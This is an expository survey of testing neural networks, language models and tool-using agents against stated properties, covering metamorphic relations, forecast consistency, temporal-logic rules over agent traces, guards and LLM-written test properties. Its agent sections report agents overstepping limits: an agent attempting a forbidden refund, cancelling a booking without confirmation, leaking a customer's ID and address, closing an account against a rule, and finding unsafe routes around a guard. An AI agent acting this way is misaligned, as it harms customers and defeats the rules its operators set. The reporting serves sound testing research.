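Later researchers therefore proposed finer measures. DeepGauge, as described in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), divides the range of each neuron's output during training into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. It also counts outputs beyond that range. Other measures look at combinations of neurons, relationships between neighbouring layers, or only the most important neurons (*Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, 2023). *NPC* (2022) notes that a coarse measure can miss parts of the network's decision logic, while a very fine one requires a huge number of inputs.

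A finer measure is useful only if test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of subsets of test inputs with the number of faults each subset revealed. The study included neuron coverage, four DeepGauge measures and two measures of how surprising an input is compared with the training data. One of the surprise measures had no statistically significant correlation with faults for any dataset or model. The study concluded that coverage metrics are not a good indicator of fault detection.

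Supporters of coverage replied that earlier researchers had measured the wrong thing. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that neurons in a layer work together, so counting them one at a time loses most of the information. Its measure, NLC, is based on the distribution of a whole layer's outputs, and the paper reports that it correlates with a test set's diversity and ability to reveal faults. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) instead measures coverage of "critical pathways", the chains of neurons that matter most to the network's decisions. Higher coverage of these pathways correlated with a higher failure rate in all the models tested.

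These results are evidence that some internal measures relate to faults, but not that the original measure does. In both papers, the researchers evaluated a measure they had designed. A correlation also doesn't show that raising coverage causes a search to find more faults, since unusual or heavily altered inputs might both activate more neurons and be harder to classify. A better test would run a coverage-guided search and PGD on the same property, with the same number of network runs, and count the violations each finds.

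As of 2026, researchers still disagree about the newer measures, but neuron coverage is little used to search for violations of stated properties. None of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 is listed as using it. Coverage may still help a tester notice that a test set is too narrow, since tests don't check the parts of a network they never activate.

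## How are language models and their agents tested against properties?

A language model's answers are harder for a program to compare than a classifier's scores, because they differ in wording and from one run to the next. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that details of the software and hardware can make answers vary between runs even when the model always picks its most probable next token. A tester therefore has to decide how to compare two answers, and how often the model may break a property before the violations count as a fault.

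### Comparing one answer with another

Most properties of free text are metamorphic relations, which compare the answers to related inputs. The most common kind requires the answer to stay the same after an edit that preserves the meaning. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that tests language models this way. In the paper's example, the tool gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area where a glacier forms is a cirque, and asked what geological features glaciers form. The model answered "unknown", which is right because the sentence doesn't mention anything that glaciers form. The tool then added stray spaces to the input, and the model answered "cirque". The answers should have matched, so the tool reported a fault.

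Other relations require the answer to change. Adding "not" to a film review should change the predicted sentiment, and swapping the names in a question about a parent and child should reverse the predicted relationship. A relation can also link several predictions. If a model predicts that one sentence implies a second, and that the second implies a third, it should not predict that the first contradicts the third.

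When the answers come from a short list, such as positive, neutral and negative, a program only has to compare labels. For free text, LLMORPH uses a small language model to score how similar two answers are in meaning. By default, answers count as the same if they score at least 0.8 and as different if they score at most 0.4. A pair that scores 0.6 counts as neither, so it violates both a relation that requires the same answer and one that requires a different answer.

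Whether a relation holds depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues give the example that a review should keep its sentiment label when "good" becomes "excellent". That is reasonable if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but if the model rates sentiment on a numerical scale, the rating may rightly go up.

Because answers vary between runs, a single violation may be a fluke. A tester can therefore set a limit, such as "the two answers may disagree in at most 5% of runs". Suppose the answers to a pair of inputs disagree in three runs out of ten. If the true rate were 5%, three or more disagreements would occur only about 1.2% of the time, so three are strong evidence that the model exceeds the limit. At least one disagreement would occur 40% of the time, so a single one is weak evidence. This calculation is valid only if the tester chose the pair beforehand. A search that tries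 1,000 pairs, all with a true rate of 5%, will find about a dozen with three or more disagreements. The tester should therefore rerun any suspicious pair and count only the new runs.

### Half a million tests of three models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used LLMORPH for a much larger experiment. They reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 distinct relations for 24 tasks, such as translation and summarising. They implemented 36 of the relations for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two things in a text. For each task, they drew 1,000 inputs from a public dataset.

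They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Hermes 2, an open model. On average, the models violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes at 21%. The violation rate depended much more on the relation than on the model, as these examples show.

| Change to the input | Required answer | Tests violated |
|---|---|---|
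| Paraphrase the text | Same | 17% |
| Add a random sentence at the end | Same | 11% |
| Add a negation | Different | 27% |
| Remove the keywords | Different | 39% |
| Swap two things in a one-way relationship | Reversed | 80% |
| Combine two implications into a chain | Not "contradiction" | Under 1% |

The models did well on the last relation partly because it rules out only one of three possible answers. In about 27% of all tests, the model satisfied the relation even though its answer to the original input was wrong.

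The researchers then read a sample of the violations to see how many were real faults. They picked three at random for each combination of model, task and relation, for a total of 937 according to the paper's summary and 967 according to its results. About 60% of these were real. A relation with a handful of violations counted as much in the sample as one with thousands, so the share of real faults among all the violations could be different, and one can't multiply 60% by 18% to get the true fault rate.

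The most common cause of false alarms was a bad edit. One relation requires the answer to stay the same when the question contains a spelling mistake, but the tool misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which may have made the question too hard to understand. Others came from comparing the answers. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related might answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are right. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so choosing the relations well could make a developer's results far more reliable. Cho and colleagues recommend the swap in the table, which had many violations and few false alarms.

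They also repeated all 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times. About 62% failed at least six times, and only 8% failed just once, so most violations were not flukes. But repetition is a poor way to remove false alarms, because rerunning a test does not correct a bad edit. Of the tests with a faulty edit, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of those that found real faults. The researchers did not repeat the tests that had passed, some of which would probably have failed on another try.

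A violation is also harder to fix than an ordinary bug. Terragni notes that a failed test of ordinary software can be traced to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a metamorphic violation may lie in billions of parameters. Developers can reword the prompt or filter the output, but the cause may remain.

### Newer models

All three models are now old. The 2026 paper on LLMORPH reports the same runs, so it isn't a replication. Studies of newer models have been narrower, and their results differ.

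*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 families of questions, each consisting of a logic question and several rewordings. One type of rewording turns "if it rains, the road gets wet" into "if the road isn't wet, it isn't raining". GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but its answers were consistent across the whole family in only 86.6% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini was equally accurate on the originals but consistent in only 60.3% of families. Letting it reason for longer raised its consistency to 85.4%. The same setting did not improve the larger model's consistency and reduced its accuracy to 92.9%. The most consistent model was o4-mini, at 96.9%.

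Newer models did better on two other kinds of test. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93.6% of 515 altered exam questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash answered 91.5%. The most damaging alteration, which replaced every option with an irrelevant one and added "none of the above", caused 12 of GPT-5's 33 errors. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) asked models whether a restructured program still behaved the same, then asked again after harmless edits such as new comments or unused variables. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B performed about as well after the edits as before.

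None of these studies repeats the 36 relations, so they can't show how far the 18% has fallen. They do suggest that current models handle superficial edits well but are less reliable when the logical form of a question changes.

### Forecasts that nobody can mark yet

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed consistency tests for models that might become better than the people judging them. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of two equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse in some years, which a record can't do. A model making legal judgements granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

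*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) states such checks as formulas. If *F*(*P*) is the probability that a model gives to event *P*, four of them are:

- *F*(*P*) + *F*(not *P*) = 1.
- If *P* and *Q* mean the same thing, *F*(*P*) = *F*(*Q*).
- If *P* implies *Q*, *F*(*P*) ≤ *F*(*Q*).
- *F*(*P*) + *F*(*Q*) = *F*(*P* or *Q*) + *F*(*P* and *Q*).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a party will win an election and 0.5 that it won't. Someone who could trade at those prices would sell a bet on each outcome, each paying 1 if it comes true, and collect 1.10. Exactly one bet pays out, so the seller keeps 0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. The profit measures how badly the forecasts conflict, so a search could try to maximise it, much as the car searches minimise the robustness value.

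*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured this profit for 15 models. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a stock's future price for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit was about 0.2% of the money staked, and it reached 1% in six of the 100 cases. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%, so the forecasts were inconsistent, though usually not by much.

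Training a model to forecast seems to make its forecasts somewhat more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model with reinforcement learning and ran the consistency checks before and after. Violations measured by guaranteed profit fell by 15% overall and by 67% on the check for implications, but they rose on the check for negation.

A more direct remedy is to make the forecaster compare its own answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that forecasting systems usually take each question separately, so they may give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%, even though the first outcome implies the second. The paper's method generates a cluster of related questions, has the system forecast each one, and reconciles the answers. This improved both consistency and accuracy.

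Accuracy has to be part of the test, because a model that answers 0.5 to every question passes all four of the checks above.

### A rule over tool calls

An *agent* is a language model that can call tools, such as programs that look up a booking or delete a file. Testers check an agent's *trace*, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results, because a consistency check on the final answer would miss most of what can go wrong. For example, the agent may delete the wrong file and still give a good answer.

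Rules about the order of events fit naturally into *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a relative of STL in which the facts at each step are simply true or false. "No deletion before confirmation" becomes

(¬delete U confirm) ∨ G ¬delete.

The first half means that no deletion happens until a confirmation does. The second half covers runs in which the agent never deletes anything. Suppose an agent leaves this trace:

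| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to tidy a folder |
| 2 | The agent asks whether to delete draft.txt |
| 3 | The user says yes |
| 4 | The agent deletes draft.txt |
| 5 | The agent deletes notes.txt |

The confirmation comes at step 3, and the agent deletes nothing at steps 1 and 2, so the run satisfies the rule. But nobody agreed to lose notes.txt. The rule is too weak because one confirmation permits every later deletion. A better version applies to each file *x* separately:

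for every *x*, (¬delete(*x*) U confirm(*x*)) ∨ G ¬delete(*x*).

This is still true for draft.txt. For notes.txt, both halves are false because the user never confirms the deletion and the agent deletes the file at step 5, so the run is a counterexample.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides a language for rules of this kind. Its program checks a rule with a variable by substituting each value that occurs in the trace, as above. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can also compare the results of different calls. One of its rules requires a shop's agent to identify the customer before it looks up an order, and that customer must be the one who placed the order.

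A program can read tool calls directly, but a person or another system has to judge whether a message counts as a confirmation. For example, the reply "Yes, but keep anything recent" may or may not confirm deleting draft.txt. The same problem arises when a robot monitor has to turn camera images into facts.

A true-or-false rule also guides a search less than a speed limit does. AgentLTL scores a run's compliance as the weighted share of rules it satisfies. If three rules have weights of 3, 1 and 1 and the agent breaks only the first, the score is 0.4. The score does not show how close the agent came to breaking the other two.

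### Guards and fixed test sets

Much of the work that uses such rules does not search for violations. Elkoussy and Perez, for example, use their rules to score finished runs, block forbidden calls and train models. Blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models they tested, but the other two, both strong models, did slightly worse.

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which checks each tool call as the model writes it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. Their tests use scripted customers from a public benchmark. In one script, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, although its instructions forbade it. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of tests and GPT-5 in 83.7%, and Agent-C raised both to 100%. The scripts are the same for every agent,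 so these percentages measure compliance on a fixed sample.

In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), one language model controls a character in a game or a simulated home while another reads its past runs and writes new LTL rules, such as a ban on making a second wooden pickaxe. The rules then block wasteful or unsafe actions. *MANTRA* (2026) automatically generates tasks and compliance checks from procedural manuals, some of them over 50 pages long, and uses a logic solver to confirm that the checks agree with a model of the procedure. It produces a benchmark of 285 tasks and does not search for failures in response to the behavior of the agent under test.

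A guard may keep an agent within the rules without helping it finish its task. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and judged monitoring during a run to be the most mature way to enforce rules. But they describe one experiment in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet the agents found other unsafe routes and, in most settings, still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Agent-C did better, slightly raising the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 completed within the rules, so a guard's effect on task completion seems to depend a lot on how it works.

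When a program can check a rule before a tool call goes through, blocking bad calls is usually more useful than searching for them. Testers still need to search for violations of rules that depend on the conversation, and for rules that nobody thought to enforce.

### Searching for a run that breaks a rule

A tester can influence an agent's run by changing what the user says and what the tools return. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does both. It audits customer-service agents against requirements extracted from their instructions and tool descriptions, and has a language model suggest rules that these documents leave out. For instance, one airline agent's documents didn't say that only the owner of a booking may change it. When Alice asked to add a bag to Bob's booking, the agent did so and charged Bob's card.

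AgenTest rewrites each rule in the form "given this situation, when the user asks for this, then the agent must or must not do that". The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. A test of whether the agent refuses a cancellation when it should must make all four conditions false, because any one of them would be enough to allow the cancellation.

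AgenTest then looks in the agent's database for a booking that fits the situation, or edits one until it does. The agent will see that record when it looks up the booking, so this step determines the tool results. Another language model plays the customer. It starts with a straightforward request, and in later rounds follows one of 67 strategies. For example, it might give consent before the agent has listed the details, mention an item that exceeds a limit only when asked, or miss a condition by a narrow margin. AgenTest favours strategies that have already exposed violations, but still tries new ones.

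The researchers obtained 551 rules for airline, retail and telecom agents and could test 504 of them. With straightforward customers, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke only six rules. After two more rounds with the strategies, the total was 89, compared with 121 for agents running on Qwen-3.8-Flash. The full search had three times as many runs as the straightforward round, but this explains little of the increase, because violations per run also rose, from 1.2% to 7.7%. Choosing strategies at random still exposed 84 violations, so nearly all of the gain came from using the strategies rather than from how they were selected.

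These counts exclude the instructions' rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Finding violations of this rule hardly required a search, because the DeepSeek agents broke it in 69% of the straightforward tests.

In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the final state of the database did not show it. If an agent cancels a booking and the customer agrees only afterwards, the records look the same as if the agent had asked first. A rule over the order of steps in the trace catches this violation.

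AgenTest tests one rule at a time, so it can miss faults that appear only when a customer wants several things. Other methods found some of these faults in long conversations, such as one where the customer booked a flight and then asked for compensation. AgenTest also needs the agent's instructions and a database it can reset.

### Testing through the chat window alone

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that tests an agent using only the conversation. The tool first explores the agent in a dozen or so short chats, and a language model labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation". From these labels, AgentEval maps which activity followed which, then writes tests for each activity. A test repeats the conversation up to that point and then does something awkward,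 such as saying yes before the agent has asked or withdrawing the request.

The tool generated up to 50 of these tests for each of four agents, and the experiment was repeated five times. On average, the tests covered 39 to 46 distinct checks per agent. Tests written without specific target activities covered two to seven fewer checks.

A language model judged each conversation, and a second model with access to the agent's source code reviewed the verdicts. They agreed on 81 failures, but the researchers could confirm only 43 of them. The confirmed ones are serious enough:

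- An airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking as soon as the customer gave a reason, without asking for confirmation. The customer withdrew the request in the next message.
- A retail agent refused to show someone else's order, but revealed the owner's user ID and the city, state and ZIP code of the delivery address.
- A banking agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was on its way, although its own search had just returned the rule against this.

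AgentEval's judge can't detect a fault that never appears in the conversation, for example when the agent changes a record without reporting it.

### Several agents at once

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests applications in which several agents work together. One application makes short videos, with separate agents for the script, the voice, the pictures and the final assembly. The assembly agent is supposed to end the job once the video is ready, but the settings don't let an agent take two turns in a row. It therefore can't signal that it has finished, and the program loops.

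FLARE reads the source code to work out what each agent should do and which sequences of agents are possible. It then changes the user's request, the agents' descriptions or the order in which they start, and keeps the changes that lead to behaviour it hasn't seen before. This is coverage-guided testing again, but it counts agents' tasks and interactions instead of neurons. FLARE found 56 previously unknown failures in 16 open-source applications. It checks for violations only after the search has run out of time, so the search gives no priority to runs that nearly failed. When FLARE has changed an agent's description, a failure it finds may not occur in the original application.

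### Requirements that resist a formula

These methods work best when the written requirements name definite actions. In AgenTest's straightforward tests, a program could decide 85% of the checks from tool calls and records. A language model judged the rest and had to support each verdict with quotations, which the program checked against the trace. Even so, people confirmed only 161 of the 195 violations AgenTest reported.

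Developers also want to audit models against broader requirements, such as being "helpful", "harmless" and "unbiased", which Zheng and colleagues describe as hard to turn into exact checks. An auditor can still have one model invent situations and another judge the replies, but almost every verdict then depends on the judge. As with learned judges of robot videos, the search will also find cases that the judge wrongly flags, so people need to read the reported conversations before treating them as violations.

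## Who writes the properties, and how often are they wrong?

Engineers wrote the transmission requirements, and programmers usually write the properties for QuickCheck and Hypothesis. AgenTest had a language model extract rules from an agent's instructions, and other tools now do the same with documentation and code. An error in a property, whoever writes it, can make a search miss real faults or report faults that don't exist.

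### Four kinds of faulty property

A property is too weak if it accepts wrong behaviour. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the property only requires the answer to be in the list, a function that returns the smallest number passes every test.

A property is vacuously true if it holds only because its condition never arises. Requirement AT6a limits the car's early speed only if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. If an engineer typed 300 by mistake, no drive would meet the condition, because even an idling engine turns faster than that. The robustness value would be positive however fast the car went. Counting the drives that meet the condition would expose the mistake.

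A property that is too strict raises false alarms by rejecting correct behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that returns the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. One faulty specification accepts only positions in the list, so it rejects −1 even when that is the right answer. A tester can also cause false alarms by using inputs that the program isn't required to handle, such as an empty list when the program finds the largest number in a list.

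Finally, a property can state the wrong requirement. Suppose an agent may delete a file only if the user has confirmed. Someone might write this as "if the user confirms, the agent deletes the file". That rule allows unconfirmed deletions, and the agent violates it by keeping a file that the user agreed to delete.

If a property rejects a correct input-output pair, it causes a false alarm, which someone will probably investigate. But if it accepts an incorrect pair, the test passes. People rarely examine passing tests, so weak and vacuous properties can go unnoticed for a long time.

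### An agent that proposes its own properties

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 popular Python packages. For each module, the agent read the code and documentation and looked for properties the code was meant to have, for example that decoding an encoded value returns the original. It wrote Hypothesis tests, ran them, and examined each failure to decide whether the code or the test was wrong.

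The agent worked through 933 modules and produced 984 bug reports, at a cost of about $5,500. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. The share may be lower across all 984 reports, because the researchers drew the sample from the 80% that Claude had scored highest. The reviewers also disagreed often before they discussed their verdicts, so even for ordinary code it isn't always obvious what counts as a bug.

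Ranking the reports helped a lot. Claude graded them all against a more detailed rubric, and 18 of the 21 that received full marks were valid.

The researchers submitted five bugs to maintainers, who merged fixes for three. One was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. Another report said that the date library python-dateutil violated the property that Easter always falls on a Sunday in some years of the Julian calendar. Its maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, because the calendars differ. In a later article, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues conclude that when code makes an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide the right property.

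### How many bugs do the properties miss?

The review shows how often the agent's reports were wrong, but not how many bugs it missed, because nobody knows how many the packages contain. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures missed bugs by planting 365 of them across 100 problems in 40 Python libraries. An agent had to find them by reading the documentation and writing Hypothesis tests. A bug counted as found if a test failed with the bug present and passed once it was removed. The researchers chose bugs that generic random inputs rarely trigger and dropped problems that two reference models both solved completely, so the results don't show how often a model would miss a typical bug.

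The share of bugs found ranged from 42.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When the prompt asked only for a failing test and didn't mention properties, Opus 4.8 found 39.3%, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug.

Many misses came from the generator rather than the property. In a sample of failures, 31% came from tests that discarded the inputs that trigger the bug, and another 31% from tests that drew values from too narrow a range. For example, if a test of a sorting function discards every list with a repeated value, it can't detect that the function drops duplicates. The property may be correct, but the test passes, like a vacuous one, because it never tries a list with duplicates.

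### Strengthening weak properties

*Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, a tool that looks for properties that are too weak. One agent writes a property, and another tries to write an incorrect version of the function that still satisfies it. If the second agent succeeds, PROBE strengthens the property to exclude that version and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of rounds.

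To measure how strong the properties were, the researchers used a program to create 695 faulty versions of 82 functions by making small changes to them. With the model Qwen3-Next-80B, PROBE detected 78% of the faulty versions, compared with 68% when the same model wrote tests without PROBE. Claude Code, a coding agent, detected 71% using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers also checked 20 tests from each of four tools by hand. All 20 from Claude Code were correct, as were 19 from PROBE and 13 from the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on its own. Claude Code's tests were the most reliable of the four but detected fewer faults than PROBE's. A model can avoid false alarms by writing properties that require very little, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that its tests are good.

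PROBE's one incorrect test came from a misleading description. The documentation of a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, states that it returns "<" if *a* < *b*, so PROBE's test required the function to rank *x*<sup>2</sup> below *x*<sup>3</sup>. But the function sorts expressions into broad classes by how fast they grow, and *x*<sup>2</sup> and *x*<sup>3</sup> are in the same class.

The researchers ran PROBE on 21 widely used libraries and submitted 56 issues. Developers confirmed 45 and fixed 32. This 80% confirmation rate isn't comparable with the 56% in the earlier study, because Li and colleagues submitted only reports that they had checked and understood. In five cases, the developers corrected the documentation rather than the code.

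### Checks that copy the code

Planted bugs don't reveal every faulty test. Suppose a function is documented only as returning a customer's orders, and the current code happens to sort them newest first. A test that requires that sorting passes on the current code but would reject a correct rewrite that sorts the orders differently.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes alternative correct implementations to test whether checks wrongly reject correct code. In each of its 291 tasks, a coding agent receives one requirement in English, the surrounding code and a working implementation, then writes checks and test inputs. The checks count as faithful if they reject a version that violates the requirement and accept every version that satisfies it.

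| Model | Rejected the violation | Rejected a correct version | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

The violations were unusually hard to detect because the researchers kept only those that the projects' own tests had missed. The false alarms are more worrying, since on 15% to 27% of tasks the agent's checks enforced a condition that was not in the requirement.

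The researchers then repeated 100 of the tasks but gave the agents the faulty implementation to work from. They told the agents to follow the written requirement, not the code, but the share of faithful checks still fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, it fell from 52% to 21%. When its checks rejected the code, Claude usually treated the checks as wrong, so it often accepted the fault. GPT-5.6-sol usually treated the code as wrong and detected almost as many violations as before, but its checks rejected the correct implementation on 29% of tasks, up from 4%.

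### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

Requirements on cars and agents often need temporal logic, which language models usually write with correct syntax but not always with the correct meaning. Dantas and colleagues found that leading models produce well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often fail to capture the intended property. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system built for the task produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended ones. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements. In one case, it left out an "eventually", so its formula required an immediate response where the reference formula allowed a later one.

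A model can also attach a time limit to the wrong part of a formula, as in an example from *SCP-NL2TL* (2026). Take the rule "whenever *p* happens, *q* must happen 12 to 50 seconds later". The correct formula is

G (*p* → F<sub>[12, 50]</sub> *q*).

Moving the interval gives

G<sub>[12, 50]</sub> (*p* → F *q*),

which ignores any *p* in the first 12 seconds of the run and lets *q* happen at any later time. Both formulas look reasonable to someone who doesn't read them closely.

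Newer models handle simple requirements better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that they often succeeded when the trigger, the response and the timing were clear. They had more trouble with permissions, exclusions and rules that differ between roles, which is a serious weakness for testing agents because many of an agent's rules concern who may do what. On one requirement, they often reversed the "if" and "then", the same mistake as in the file-deletion example.

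Some apparent errors are disagreements about how to read ambiguous English. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gave ChatGPT five ambiguous sentences. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, 11 of which matched a legitimate reading. A benchmark that accepts only one formula per sentence would have marked some of those 11 as wrong.

### Solving a problem without being able to specify it

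Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models that can solve a problem can also specify it. For 581 programming contest problems, they asked models to specify which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The models wrote these specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The researchers ran each specification on the contests' official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs.

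The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8% of problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so on 57.8%. The researchers examined 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly and that had a single correct output for each input. It had solved 153 of these (82%) in Python. Part of the gap may come from the language, since models have seen far more Python than Verus, but many of the failures were errors of meaning. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs in the tests on 76.6% of problems, but some of them also accepted invalid inputs or incorrect outputs, which lowered the pass rate to 57.8%. Tests that used only correct examples would have missed these weak specifications.

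Asking a model to review the specifications catches only some of the errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that were wrong.

### What carries over to learned systems

Most of these studies test ordinary code, where the intended behaviour is fairly definite because a function usually has a name, documentation and maintainers who can settle disputes. A language model has to respond to requests that its developers never considered, so they may have no settled intention to formalise. A model that writes properties for a language model will probably get the intended behaviour wrong more often than it does for Python packages.

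How much more often properties are wrong for learned systems than for conventional software depends on the property. "Speed below 120" is just as definite when a neural network controls the throttle. People confirmed a larger share of AgenTest's reported violations than of the sampled metamorphic violations. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that rules about definite actions cause fewer false alarms than rules about the meaning of free text.

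The tendency to copy existing behaviour is more dangerous with learned systems. If a model infers an agent's rules from the agent's past conversations, it may turn habitual mistakes into requirements. The written instructions are a safer source, but they may omit important rules, as the airline's instructions omitted a rule about changing someone else's booking.

Testers can also adapt the methods of PROBE and SpecGuardBench to test a rule before searching with it. For the deletion rule, they could take a recorded run in which the agent behaved correctly and insert a deletion that nobody confirmed. The rule should reject the edited run. They could then make a harmless change to the original run, such as rewording the agent's question, and check that the rule still accepts it. This takes little effort and needs no access to the model's weights, but someone must know which edited runs are acceptable.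 For a requirement such as "be helpful", people may disagree about that too, and testing can't resolve the disagreement.

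## Does guided search find more violations than random sampling?

Guided search usually needs fewer simulations than uniform random sampling to find a violation when violations are rare. Random sampling draws inputs evenly from the allowed range and ignores earlier results, whereas guided search uses those results to choose new inputs. When violations are common, guided search offers little advantage, and some guided tools fail to find violations of requirements that random sampling violates every time.

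Most of the evidence comes from the yearly competition between falsification tools. In 2026, Khandait and colleagues asked each team to run ten separate searches per requirement, each with up to 1,500 simulations. They also reported the results of uniform random sampling.

Random sampling did well on benchmarks that are meant to be challenging. In the fixed-format track, where inputs hold constant levels and jump only at set times, it found a violation in all ten searches on 15 of the 22 requirements it was tested on. In the free-form track, where teams choose how to encode the inputs, it did so on 12 of 18. That track has 22 requirements, but according to Khandait's 2025 report, nobody ran random sampling on the aircraft, the steam condenser or two of the magnet requirements.

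### Easy, hard and reversed cases

The table shows five requirements from the fixed-format track. Each entry gives the number of successful searches out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those searches.

| Requirement | Random sampling | Best guided tool | Weakest guided tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT53: the car stays in third gear for at least 2.5 seconds | 10 (1.5) | ForeSee: 10 (1.3) | FlexiFal: 10 (75) |
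| CC2: the gap between the last two of five cars regularly reaches 15 | 10 (12.4) | GLLMPro: 10 (1.1) | ForeSee: 0 |
| AT6b: at low engine speed, the car stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472.2) | CRLFal: 10 (53.3) | ARIsTEO: 4 (981.8) |
| CC4: the same gap regularly stays at 8 or more for 5 seconds | 0 | CRLFal: 8 (43.6) | ARIsTEO: 0 |
| AT1: the car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | GLLMPro: 10 (1.0) | ATheNA: 0 |

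Much of this pattern depends on how rare violations are. If a fraction *p* of the allowed inputs violates a requirement, random sampling needs 1/*p* simulations on average to find one. Its chance of finding at least one within 1,500 simulations is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>1500</sup>, which is almost 100% when *p* is 1%, 78% when *p* is 0.1%, and 14% when *p* is 0.01%.

About two thirds of random drives violate AT53, so it is easy to falsify and no search can do much better than random sampling. FlexiFal has to simulate an initial dataset before it starts searching, which probably explains why it took 75 simulations.

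AT1 is hard to violate because the car barely reaches 120 in 20 seconds even at full throttle. Four throttle levels and four brake levels determine each drive, and all eight have to be near one end of their range to break the limit. If each had to fall in the most extreme tenth, only one random drive in 100 million would break it. The baseline's ten searches allowed 15,000 drives, and none broke the limit. CRLFal broke it in every search, after 31 drives on average.

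In the cases where random sampling does better, it always succeeds and a guided tool often fails. A guided search can fail when its score or its model of the system leads it to the wrong inputs. ARIsTEO, for example, can use up its budget checking violations that its simple linear rule wrongly predicts. Random sampling doesn't use predictions, so a poor model doesn't affect it.

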